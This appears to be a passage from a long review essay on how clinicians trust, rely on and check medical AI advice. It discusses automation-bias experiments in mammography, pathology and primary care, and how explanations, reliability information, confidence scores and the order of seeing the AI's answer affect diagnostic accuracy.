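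The two sides also disagree about systems whose results a clinician can't check. A primary-care clinic that receives only a referral decision from a retinal photograph has no way to validate it, and Hanhart and Zohar say that calibrated reliance is then impossible in principle. They want hospitals to ask, before buying a system, what a clinician can do if she doubts its result. This is excellent advice for a CT program. But applied strictly to retinal screening, it would count against one of the best-tested uses of medical AI, in clinics where many patients would otherwise have no eye examination that year. Under calibrated trust, the clinic can rely on the result because the system has a good record with similar patients.

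The choice of word may also affect how a medical school evaluates its course. A school that aims at trust may give students a questionnaire about their attitudes, while one that aims at knowledge of a system's limits can set an exam with right and wrong answers. Educators who follow Lee and See could set the same exam, but they would have to remember not to use a trust score in its place.

### When nobody has settled the right answer

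Calibrated trust and calibrated reliance both assume that an output is right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this assumption holds only for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the possible situations, choices and consequences are known. The probabilities may be unknown, but more information could reveal them. In a large-world problem, people don't know all the possibilities, can't find them out, or haven't decided what they are trying to achieve.

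Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well calibrated, since its advice was correct. But measuring his trust wouldn't show whether he should have turned back, waited for the fog to clear or called someone with more experience.

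Benk and Sokol separate three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as left or right. The next is the choice of strategy, such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to somebody else. At the highest level, people work out their goals and options. Trusting an AI is a form of delegating, so it is one strategy among several. When researchers show people a recommendation and record whether they accept it, they have already settled the two higher levels for them.

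Many medical decisions are like the hiker's. In one hypothetical case, an 81-year-old man with advanced heart failure is in intensive care with sepsis. Software recommends a second drug to raise his blood pressure because similar patients who received it survived more often, and its estimate is accurate. The man once told his daughter that he never wanted to be kept alive on machines, but this morning he said he would put up with a lot to see his grandson's wedding next month. His doctor can't tell whether the recommendation is right until he decides what he wants, and talking to the doctor may change his decision. If she starts the drug, the usual formulas can't determine whether she relied too much on the software.

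Developers face the same problem when they choose what to predict. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built several AI displays for sepsis treatment from the records of about 30,000 intensive-care patients. They excluded data recorded after an order for comfort care only, because by then clinicians were usually no longer trying to maximise the chance of survival. That was reasonable, but it left the displays without data from after a patient's goals had changed. The doctors who tried the displays disagreed about what they should predict. One said death was the right outcome, since nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another said he thought more about getting patients off blood-pressure drugs.

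Even the diagnosis of sepsis has no fully settled right answer. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, explain that the current definition for children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means a physician has ordered a microbiological test. A hospital whose doctors order more tests will therefore tend to record more sepsis. Sokol and colleagues want software that helps doctors reason about how a patient is changing, instead of delivering ready-made conclusions. They point out that a patient who is deteriorating and one who is recovering can have the same measurements at one moment, and a model given only those measurements will make the same prediction for both.

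For the man with heart failure, such software might show what happened to similar patients with and without the second drug, including how many left hospital within a month. The doctor might also propose trying the drug for two days and then talking again. Doctors in the 2026 sepsis study often chose small trial treatments because they could learn more about a patient's condition from his response.

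But software used in a conversation about goals can influence those goals. A patient who sees his chances of survival first may come to care more about survival. Benk and Sokol count this as another problem for calibration, because the AI changes the standard people judge it by. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, people with several long-term conditions wanted doctors to explain an AI tool's outputs and put them in context. One wondered whether the tool was there to improve care or to save the NHS money.

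Advocates of calibrated trust can accept much of this. Under their approach, the doctor could trust the software's survival estimate without giving the software any authority over the man's goals, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. Benk and Sokol object to researchers using trust as a general measure of success without asking whether the problem has a right answer, but they don't call trust irrelevant.

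### What measures of reliance miss

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) extends the complaint to ordinary clinical studies. Most of these measure trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the AI's own task, and Sivaraman and colleagues think all four can misrepresent how much the software helps. Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, which a yes/no measure of acceptance can't record. A study may also show them the advice at a convenient moment, whereas on a real ward it would appear after they had placed the order. The AI's task is often a small part of what the clinician is trying to do, so a wrong diagnosis from the AI could still prompt a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also find uses that the designers didn't plan, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

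*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 intensive-care clinicians received AI advice on treating sepsis. Many followed some parts of the advice, rejected others and delayed others, which the researchers called negotiation.

In the 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 25 doctors near the end of their specialist training each worked through four complicated cases, three with an AI display. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve prescribed them. Merely seeing diuretics mentioned seems to have led doctors to consider them, regardless of what the display showed about their merits.

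For another patient, an AI display showed a history of heart-valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw it went back through the record, concluded that the problem had resolved and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The AI's prediction favoured giving less fluid, so a measure of agreement would have recorded these four doctors as rejecting the prediction, although the AI had clearly changed what they did.

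These findings show that software can influence doctors in ways that acceptance rates miss. The study didn't establish whether the patients would have done better with diuretics or extra fluid, so we can't tell whether the influence was good. A display that makes doctors think of a harmful drug would also count as "supporting reasoning" in this sense. The samples were also tiny, with five or six doctors for each display and case.

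### Outcomes take time, and the alert needs an answer now

Hospitals could measure whether patients do better, but this takes large trials because patients sometimes recover after bad decisions and die after good ones, especially when they have sepsis. If a program reduced deaths from 20% to 18%, a valuable improvement, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual formula. An experiment on whether a new display raises the share of doctors who reject a planted wrong answer from 50% to 70% would need only about 90 doctors in each group, making one decision each. Hospitals can run such an experiment in weeks, whereas the vendor may have replaced the software by the time a patient trial finishes. Some trials have measured patient outcomes, but a hospital can't run one for every update.

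Benk and Sokol would instead judge the decision process, by asking whether the decision-maker framed the problem around her real goals and picked a suitable strategy. This avoids waiting for outcomes and protects a careful doctor from blame for bad luck. They admit that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after his head injury. The process would also be hard to score, because experts would have to agree on what a good one looks like, and intensive-care doctors in the same hospital system already differ widely in how they treat sepsis.

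Whatever a hospital measures, someone still has to respond to the AI's recommendation. The doctors in the 2026 study used the AI in inventive ways, but they also rejected its plans very often and sometimes adopted one outright. For one patient, all six doctors who saw a direct recommendation adopted it. Sivaraman and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that researchers shouldn't drop measures of trust and reliance altogether, and suggest using them in more realistic settings.

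The doctor treating the man with heart failure faces both problems. Talking to him may settle what he wants, and no measure of her trust in the software would help with that. If he chooses to try for the wedding, she still has to decide whether to believe the estimate that the second drug will improve his chances.

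## Whether clinicians notice when the advice is wrong

Calibrated trust means relying on good outputs more than bad ones, which a clinician can do only if she can tell them apart. Rules that keep a human in charge of the decision depend on the same ability. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare. If clinicians rarely notice wrong advice, their approval protects patients much less than it appears to.

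The other positions depend less on this ability. Someone who would leave a proven system unchecked could welcome evidence that clinicians miss most errors, because a check that finds few errors mostly takes up time. Someone who would distrust a system until it has proven reliable could use the same evidence to argue that hospitals can't count on staff to catch errors that testing missed.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

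In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to only 45.5% with wrong ones.

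This was a simulation, so no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with unaided reading. If inexperienced readers would have scored 65% unaided, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 45, so the 60-point gap would overstate the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading as signals that need further testing. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the wrong suggestions misled many readers.

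### Misled by the AI, or wrong anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by hiding the software's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

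In the 51 consultations where doctors could see the AI's leading suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 29 times (57%). In the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it 19 times (40%). Much of the apparent over-reliance therefore probably came from difficult cases that led the doctor and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, showing the suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase, so the trial was too small to show whether wrong suggestions misled doctors a lot or not at all.

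The assistant did help overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the correct one was among them 75% of the time with the AI and 62% without it. But the unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, so the AI's advantage might be smaller in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The benefit seemed to depend on how hard the case was. Accuracy rose by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by about 8 in the easiest, possibly because the AI distracted doctors who would have been right without it. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as only a hypothesis. They classified a case as easy if the unaided doctors had got it right, but each case had only about three unaided consultations. Some cases would have looked easy by luck, and accuracy on those would probably have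 fallen the next time with or without AI.

Researchers can also test whether AI changes a clinician's mind by having her do the same task twice, first without AI and then with it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI was a working model, and its errors were real rather than planted. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some images came from sources unlike its training data.

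Laboratories need tumour cells to make up at least 25% of a sample for one common kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided assessments, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. These switches corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Even so, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. When they had no time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

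Both results are possible because experts tended to move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 20% but the AI estimates 40%. If she settles on 30%, she has moved only halfway towards the AI's figure but has still wrongly placed the sample above the minimum needed for testing. The laboratory may then run a test on too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

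Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as a 7% rate of automation bias and note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties. The 7% can't be compared directly with the higher mammography figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher among the assessments in which a wrong AI could have overturned a right answer. However, experts repeating a difficult estimate after two weeks would sometimes change from a right answer to a wrong one by chance, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes.

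### Judging a reasoning model's answers

Software that marks an image gives a clinician little to judge except the mark. A reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, can also show her how it reached its conclusion. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians preferred the right answers from such a model. The study used OpenAI's o3 on 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources. One version of o3 could search the literature and use tools such as clinical calculators, and another couldn't. The study also included GPT-4o, an older model, which gave answers without showing any reasoning.

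Three physicians ranked the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust. They defined over-reliance as ranking a wrong answer first and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third:

| | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| **o3 with tools** | 49 of about 205 (24%) | 5 of about 110 (5%) |
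| **o3 without tools** | 67 of about 245 (27%) | 37 of about 70 (53%) |

The physicians separated right from wrong fairly well for the version with tools, ranking about 95% of its right answers first but only 24% of its wrong ones. But the ranking makes both over-reliance and aversion hard to interpret. One answer had to come first in every case, so a physician who thought all three were bad still ranked one first, and the researchers counted her as over-relying on it. If both versions of o3 were right, one of them had to come second or third, which probably accounts for some of the 53% aversion to the version without tools.

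The study also included only three physicians, and they treated no patients. Yan and colleagues used another AI model to mark the answers as right or wrong. They ran o3 in June 2025, choosing it over newer models because it displayed its tool use in detail. Their figures may not apply to a doctor using a current model that shows less of its work and makes fewer mistakes.

### Experience and time pressure

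Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary-care doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, said that experts can compare an AI's explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

The pathology experiment supports the same conclusion. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their unaided estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average was about 0.5, and it fell by about 0.06 with each higher bracket of experience, from under 5 years to over 15.

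That measure captures reliance on good advice as well as bad. An expert who moves less towards every AI estimate will avoid some errors but miss some corrections. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. Experience may therefore raise both rates in the earlier arithmetic, the share of wrong AI answers that clinicians override and the share of right ones they override.

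Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to whether the advice is right. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and they moved further towards its estimates on the images where they felt more confident with its help. An expert may feel sure of an AI-aided answer because the AI's answer matched her own, or because she came to accept the AI's.

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates, by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.48 without it. They made harmful changes equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference could be due to chance. A countdown on each image also doesn't closely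 match the time pressure in a real laboratory, where a pathologist can spend longer on a puzzling slide if she hurries through the others.

### Learning from patients who recover

Clinicians who can't spot a wrong output at first might still learn from their patients' outcomes. A doctor who has used a system for a year should have some idea of where it fails, and advocates of calibrated trust often assume she does. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this by giving physicians an AI that was wrong and showing them the evidence against it.

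In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

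The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how effective it was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was nearly right for the other patients, at 51, but too high for the highly sensitive group, at 69.5.

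Acting on the labels made them look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who only remembered which patients did well would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups and notice that they recovered equally often.

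The second experiment, with 118 different physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The "highly sensitive" label was also meaningless, but the physicians treated 78% of the patients who had it and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

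Some physicians may have misunderstood the question and rated how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have got better anyway. The ratings for the highly sensitive group, 69.5 and 67.6, are very close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. This misunderstanding could explain why physicians rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it 20 points lower for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

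Each physician also saw too few patients to rule out a small difference between the groups. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates could easily differ by 10 or 15 points by chance. But chance differences would have favoured each group about equally often, so they should mostly have cancelled out across more than a hundred physicians. The gap in the physicians' average ratings must have come largely from the labels.

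Vinas and colleagues raise a more difficult objection themselves, which is that following the AI's classification might have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors normally work within established classifications and need a strong reason to question them. This defends their decisions about whom to treat better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

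It's also unclear how much the AI mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment by the same team, members of the public showed the same pattern even though the researchers hadn't told them the labels came from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' attitudes to AI made no measurable difference to how they used the labels. The effect may occur whenever an apparent authority sorts patients into groups, in which case a mistaken guideline could mislead doctors in the same way.

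If experience works like this on a ward, a clinician could grow more confident in a system without good reason. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for a patient who doesn't have sepsis. The nurse calls a doctor, who gives antibiotics, and the patient goes home well. To the nurse, this looks just like a case of sepsis caught early. After fifty such patients, she may honestly say she knows from experience that the alerts work.

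Some medical feedback is much easier to learn from. If a radiologist follows the software's advice to order a biopsy and the lump is harmless, the laboratory report will directly contradict the advice, so she doesn't need to compare recovery rates across groups of patients. But she may never learn about the cancers that she and the software both missed, unless they turn up later and somebody tells her.

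### When clinicians have something to check

Most of the experiments showed clinicians an output and recorded how they responded. Lebovitz and colleagues instead studied radiologists during their ordinary work and found that only those reading chest CT scans examined the software's results closely.

Radiologists could use the scans to check when they were in doubt. If the software marked a nodule that a radiologist hadn't seen, she could look at the neighbouring slices to find out whether it was really a blood vessel. A radiologist reading a single X-ray of a hand couldn't check in this way.

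This helps explain differences between the experiments. A pathologist with ten seconds can zoom in on an image but can't count the cells, so she can compare the AI's number only with her own rough impression. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* could check the labels, but they had to keep four running totals in their heads. A physician reading o3's answers could look for a step in the reasoning that conflicted with the patient's history. Clinicians can still miss errors when they have the means to check, as radiologists did with mammograms, which also contain evidence they can examine. But without the means, telling clinicians to be more careful won't help much.

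In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who had tried a decision-support system said they often relied on their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's reasons. That protects patients if the output is wrong and the physician is right, but the physician hasn't found an error. She would also have rejected a correct recommendation if its reasons were just as hard to follow.

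### From experiments to the ward

Real systems that have passed proper testing are usually wrong less often than the AI in these experiments:

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | What clinicians could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms | The mammogram |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations | A simulated patient who answered questions |
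| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | The image, without the patient's history |
| Yan and colleagues | About 205 of 315 answers, for o3 with tools | A written case with images, and the model's reasoning |
| Vinas and colleagues | The labels carried no information | The outcomes of 60 patients |

Rarer errors mean less harm if clinicians catch the same share of them. In the simulated consultations, doctors agreed with a visible wrong diagnosis in 29 of 140 cases, about 21%. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and doctors had agreed with the same share of its errors, the figure would have fallen to about 3%. But doctors might catch a smaller share, because people tend to monitor automation less closely when it has been reliable. A doctor who has seen two hundred correct results in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, while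 participants in an experiment may suspect that somebody has planted a mistake.

Participants also risk nothing by being careless. *Do as AI say*, an experiment with eight cases on a web page, acknowledges that this setup can't fully capture the risk in a real decision. It also notes that most of its participants were less experienced physicians, who may rely on advice more. Fear of harming a patient might make a doctor check more thoroughly, but it might also make her follow the software if she thinks rejecting correct advice would be harder to defend than following wrong advice.

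On a ward, clinicians usually have more information than an experiment gives them. They can examine the patient, order another test, call a colleague, or wait an hour and look again. Adam Hart rejected the sepsis protocol because of a catheter he could see, and an experiment that showed him only the alert could not have measured that. This extra information is probably the best reason to think clinicians catch more errors in practice than in simulations. It applies much less to a radiologist reading a list of screening films, because that job is quite similar to the experiment.

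It is hard to tell from hospital records whether clinicians notice wrong advice, because the records rarely include what a doctor would have decided without the software. To find out, a hospital would need something like the hidden suggestions in the Madrid trial, along with a reliable diagnosis for each patient.

Most of these experiments also showed clinicians a wrong answer. Errors of omission may be harder to catch, because there is no wrong mark to examine. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

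## Whether explanations, reliability information and workflow can correct trust

If clinicians often miss wrong advice, designers might help them by having the software explain its answer, report how reliable it is, or wait to show the answer until the clinician has recorded her own view. Hospitals could also train clinicians to recognise where a system fails.

Some of these remedies may seem to work only because they make clinicians trust the system less. Suppose an AI gives the right yes/no answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a clinician overrides 40 of its 100 wrong answers and 27 of its 900 right ones, so she makes 913 correct decisions. The hospital then adds a warning that AI makes mistakes, and she overrides 50 of the wrong answers but also 54 of the right ones. She follows fewer wrong answers, but her correct decisions fall to 896. If a different remedy helped her catch the same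 50 errors without rejecting any more right answers, she would make 923 correct decisions. Both remedies would get the same result in a study that counts only how often people follow wrong advice.

### How an explanation could expose an error or hide it

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the program's answer. Suppose a program reports a collapsed lung, and the heat map highlights a chest drain already in place. The program has probably detected the treatment instead of the disease, so the doctor should study the lung herself. If the heat map instead highlights a skin fold that the program has mistaken for the edge of a lung, the doctor learns that the fold influenced the answer, which she could have guessed, but not why the program misread it. She may still take the highlighting as evidence that the program is right.

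A written explanation gives a clinician more to check. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who noticed that an AI had wrongly reported that a patient had a fever. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), slightly below the usual threshold. To catch the error, the physician only had to compare a sentence with the record, and the AI corrected itself when told.

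But a written explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In an example from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A separate language model then generated an explanation for that diagnosis, which included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetric too. The explanation couldn't show how the classifier had gone wrong, because the language model had generated it to fit the classifier's answer.

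A model that explains its own answer may do something similar. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's step-by-step reasoning can justify an answer after the fact and leave out what produced it. A doctor can still use the explanation to check facts about the patient, but she shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

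### What explanations did in experiments

Early studies mostly tested whether explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. Most didn't test whether the AI's advice deserved that trust.

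One of the ten, by Gaube and colleagues, also measured accuracy. Internal and emergency medicine physicians read X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with marks on the image, but their trust in the AI barely changed. The marks did not clearly help radiologists. In another, Naiseh and colleagues found that physicians and pharmacists in cancer care often skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant. Some misunderstood the explanations or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

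Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in a randomised experiment in which some of the AI's advice was systematically biased. According to Bokov and colleagues, the biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. This seriously weakened the idea that doctors would spot a faulty model if they could see which parts of an image it was using.

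Visual explanations may add little even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced those predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant.

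Explanations designed around what specialists look for have done somewhat better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them did better but 20 did worse.

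### Written explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for a language model's explanations. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including any mistakes, in one of the formats below.

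| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% for the first |
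| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column shows that radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with almost no explanation. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists' advantage with the reasoning therefore probably came mostly from cases that GPT-4 got right.

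Some of that advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to account for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI could have made the most difference.

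Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses were the most likely to give its first choice when it was wrong. This is the most surprising result, because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too soon. However, GPT-4's errors differed between formats, and each format had only four to seven. Some of the radiologists might also have made the same mistakes without AI.

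### The same explanation for doctors and the public

Xu and colleagues tested whether the value of an explanation depends on who reads it. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary-care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI.

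Written explanations pushed the public further towards whatever the AI predicted. When the AI was right, a prediction with a written explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, the explained prediction lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. People still gained overall because the AI was right for 10 of the 12 images each person saw. If it had been right only 60% of the time, with the same effects, people with written explanations would have done slightly worse than with no AI.

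Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with the AI's prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. Their accuracy didn't suffer when the AI was wrong. Xu says this is because experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

That is plausible, but the doctors also had much less accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and a doctor who is already wrong can't become less accurate by switching to another wrong diagnosis. The study is good evidence that doctors can benefit from AI without a written explanation, but weaker evidence that they would resist a wrong answer about a disease they usually recognise.

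### Overall accuracy and performance on similar patients

A doctor can't tell from a system's overall accuracy which outputs to check. Suppose a program is right for 90% of chest X-rays but only 60% of those from patients who have had lung surgery. If the display for one of these patients shows that the program was right for 24 of 40 similar patients, she has a reason to read that X-ray more carefully, and to accept the program's output more readily when a patient hasn't had lung surgery.

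In a controlled study, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (*Beyond Confidence Scores*, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, didn't improve decisions. Information about its performance on similar past cases did, and was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong, cases in which a confidence score would have misled people.

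It is unclear from the abstract whether any of the study's 272 participants were clinicians, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to doctors. A hospital would also need enough similar patients whose diagnoses it had confirmed. If the program was right for 8 of 10 such patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Reliability information will therefore be least precise for rare kinds of patients, for whom a doctor may need it most. Someone also has to decide what makes two patients similar, and a list that matches them on age and sex could fail to account for the surgery that causes the program's errors.

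### Confidence scores and warnings

Confidence scores can in theory distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but only if the scores are accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of inaccurate scores. In the study, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

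Only about a quarter of the people using the overconfident or underconfident AI recognised that its confidence scores were misleading. Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice. The AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its scores were accurate, but by only about 7 points when they were misleading in either direction.

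In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback on their answers in a practice round. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised this. People with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also came to distrust its predictions in general and rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people who received no help. Recognising cities is very different from medicine, but the result shows that a warning can lower trust in good advice as well as bad.

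Telling people about a model's weaknesses may affect their trust only slightly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 members of the UK public to rate an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Some participants first saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones, or both. Another group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

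The examples made no measurable difference to how well people's trust matched the AI's performance. Disclosing the weakness did affect how people rated individual predictions, compared with people who had seen no examples, but only by some of Ventura and colleagues' measures of performance. It had no consistent effect on trust in the system as a whole. The particular predictions people saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand.

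Ventura and colleagues measured only ratings, so the disclosure might have changed decisions without their detecting it. The disclosure also wasn't very practical, because someone who knows that a blurred photograph can mislead a program still has to judge whether a particular photograph is too blurred. A warning that appeared only on blurred images would remove the need for that judgment.

### Committing to a judgement first

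Many researchers think a clinician should record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. If she sees the AI's first, she may anchor on it, meaning she starts from it and adjusts too little. She may notice the findings that fit it and miss an alternative she would have considered on her own. If she has already recorded her diagnosis, she will easily notice any disagreement with the AI and have a reason to look again.

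Xu and colleagues assigned some participants to diagnose each image before seeing the AI's suggestion and others to see the image and suggestion together. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion from the start. This supports making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, at least as protection against the AI's errors.

Everett and colleagues found little sign of an advantage in a randomised trial of both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. The AI could also compare its analysis with the physician's, listing agreements and disagreements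 and criticising each diagnosis.

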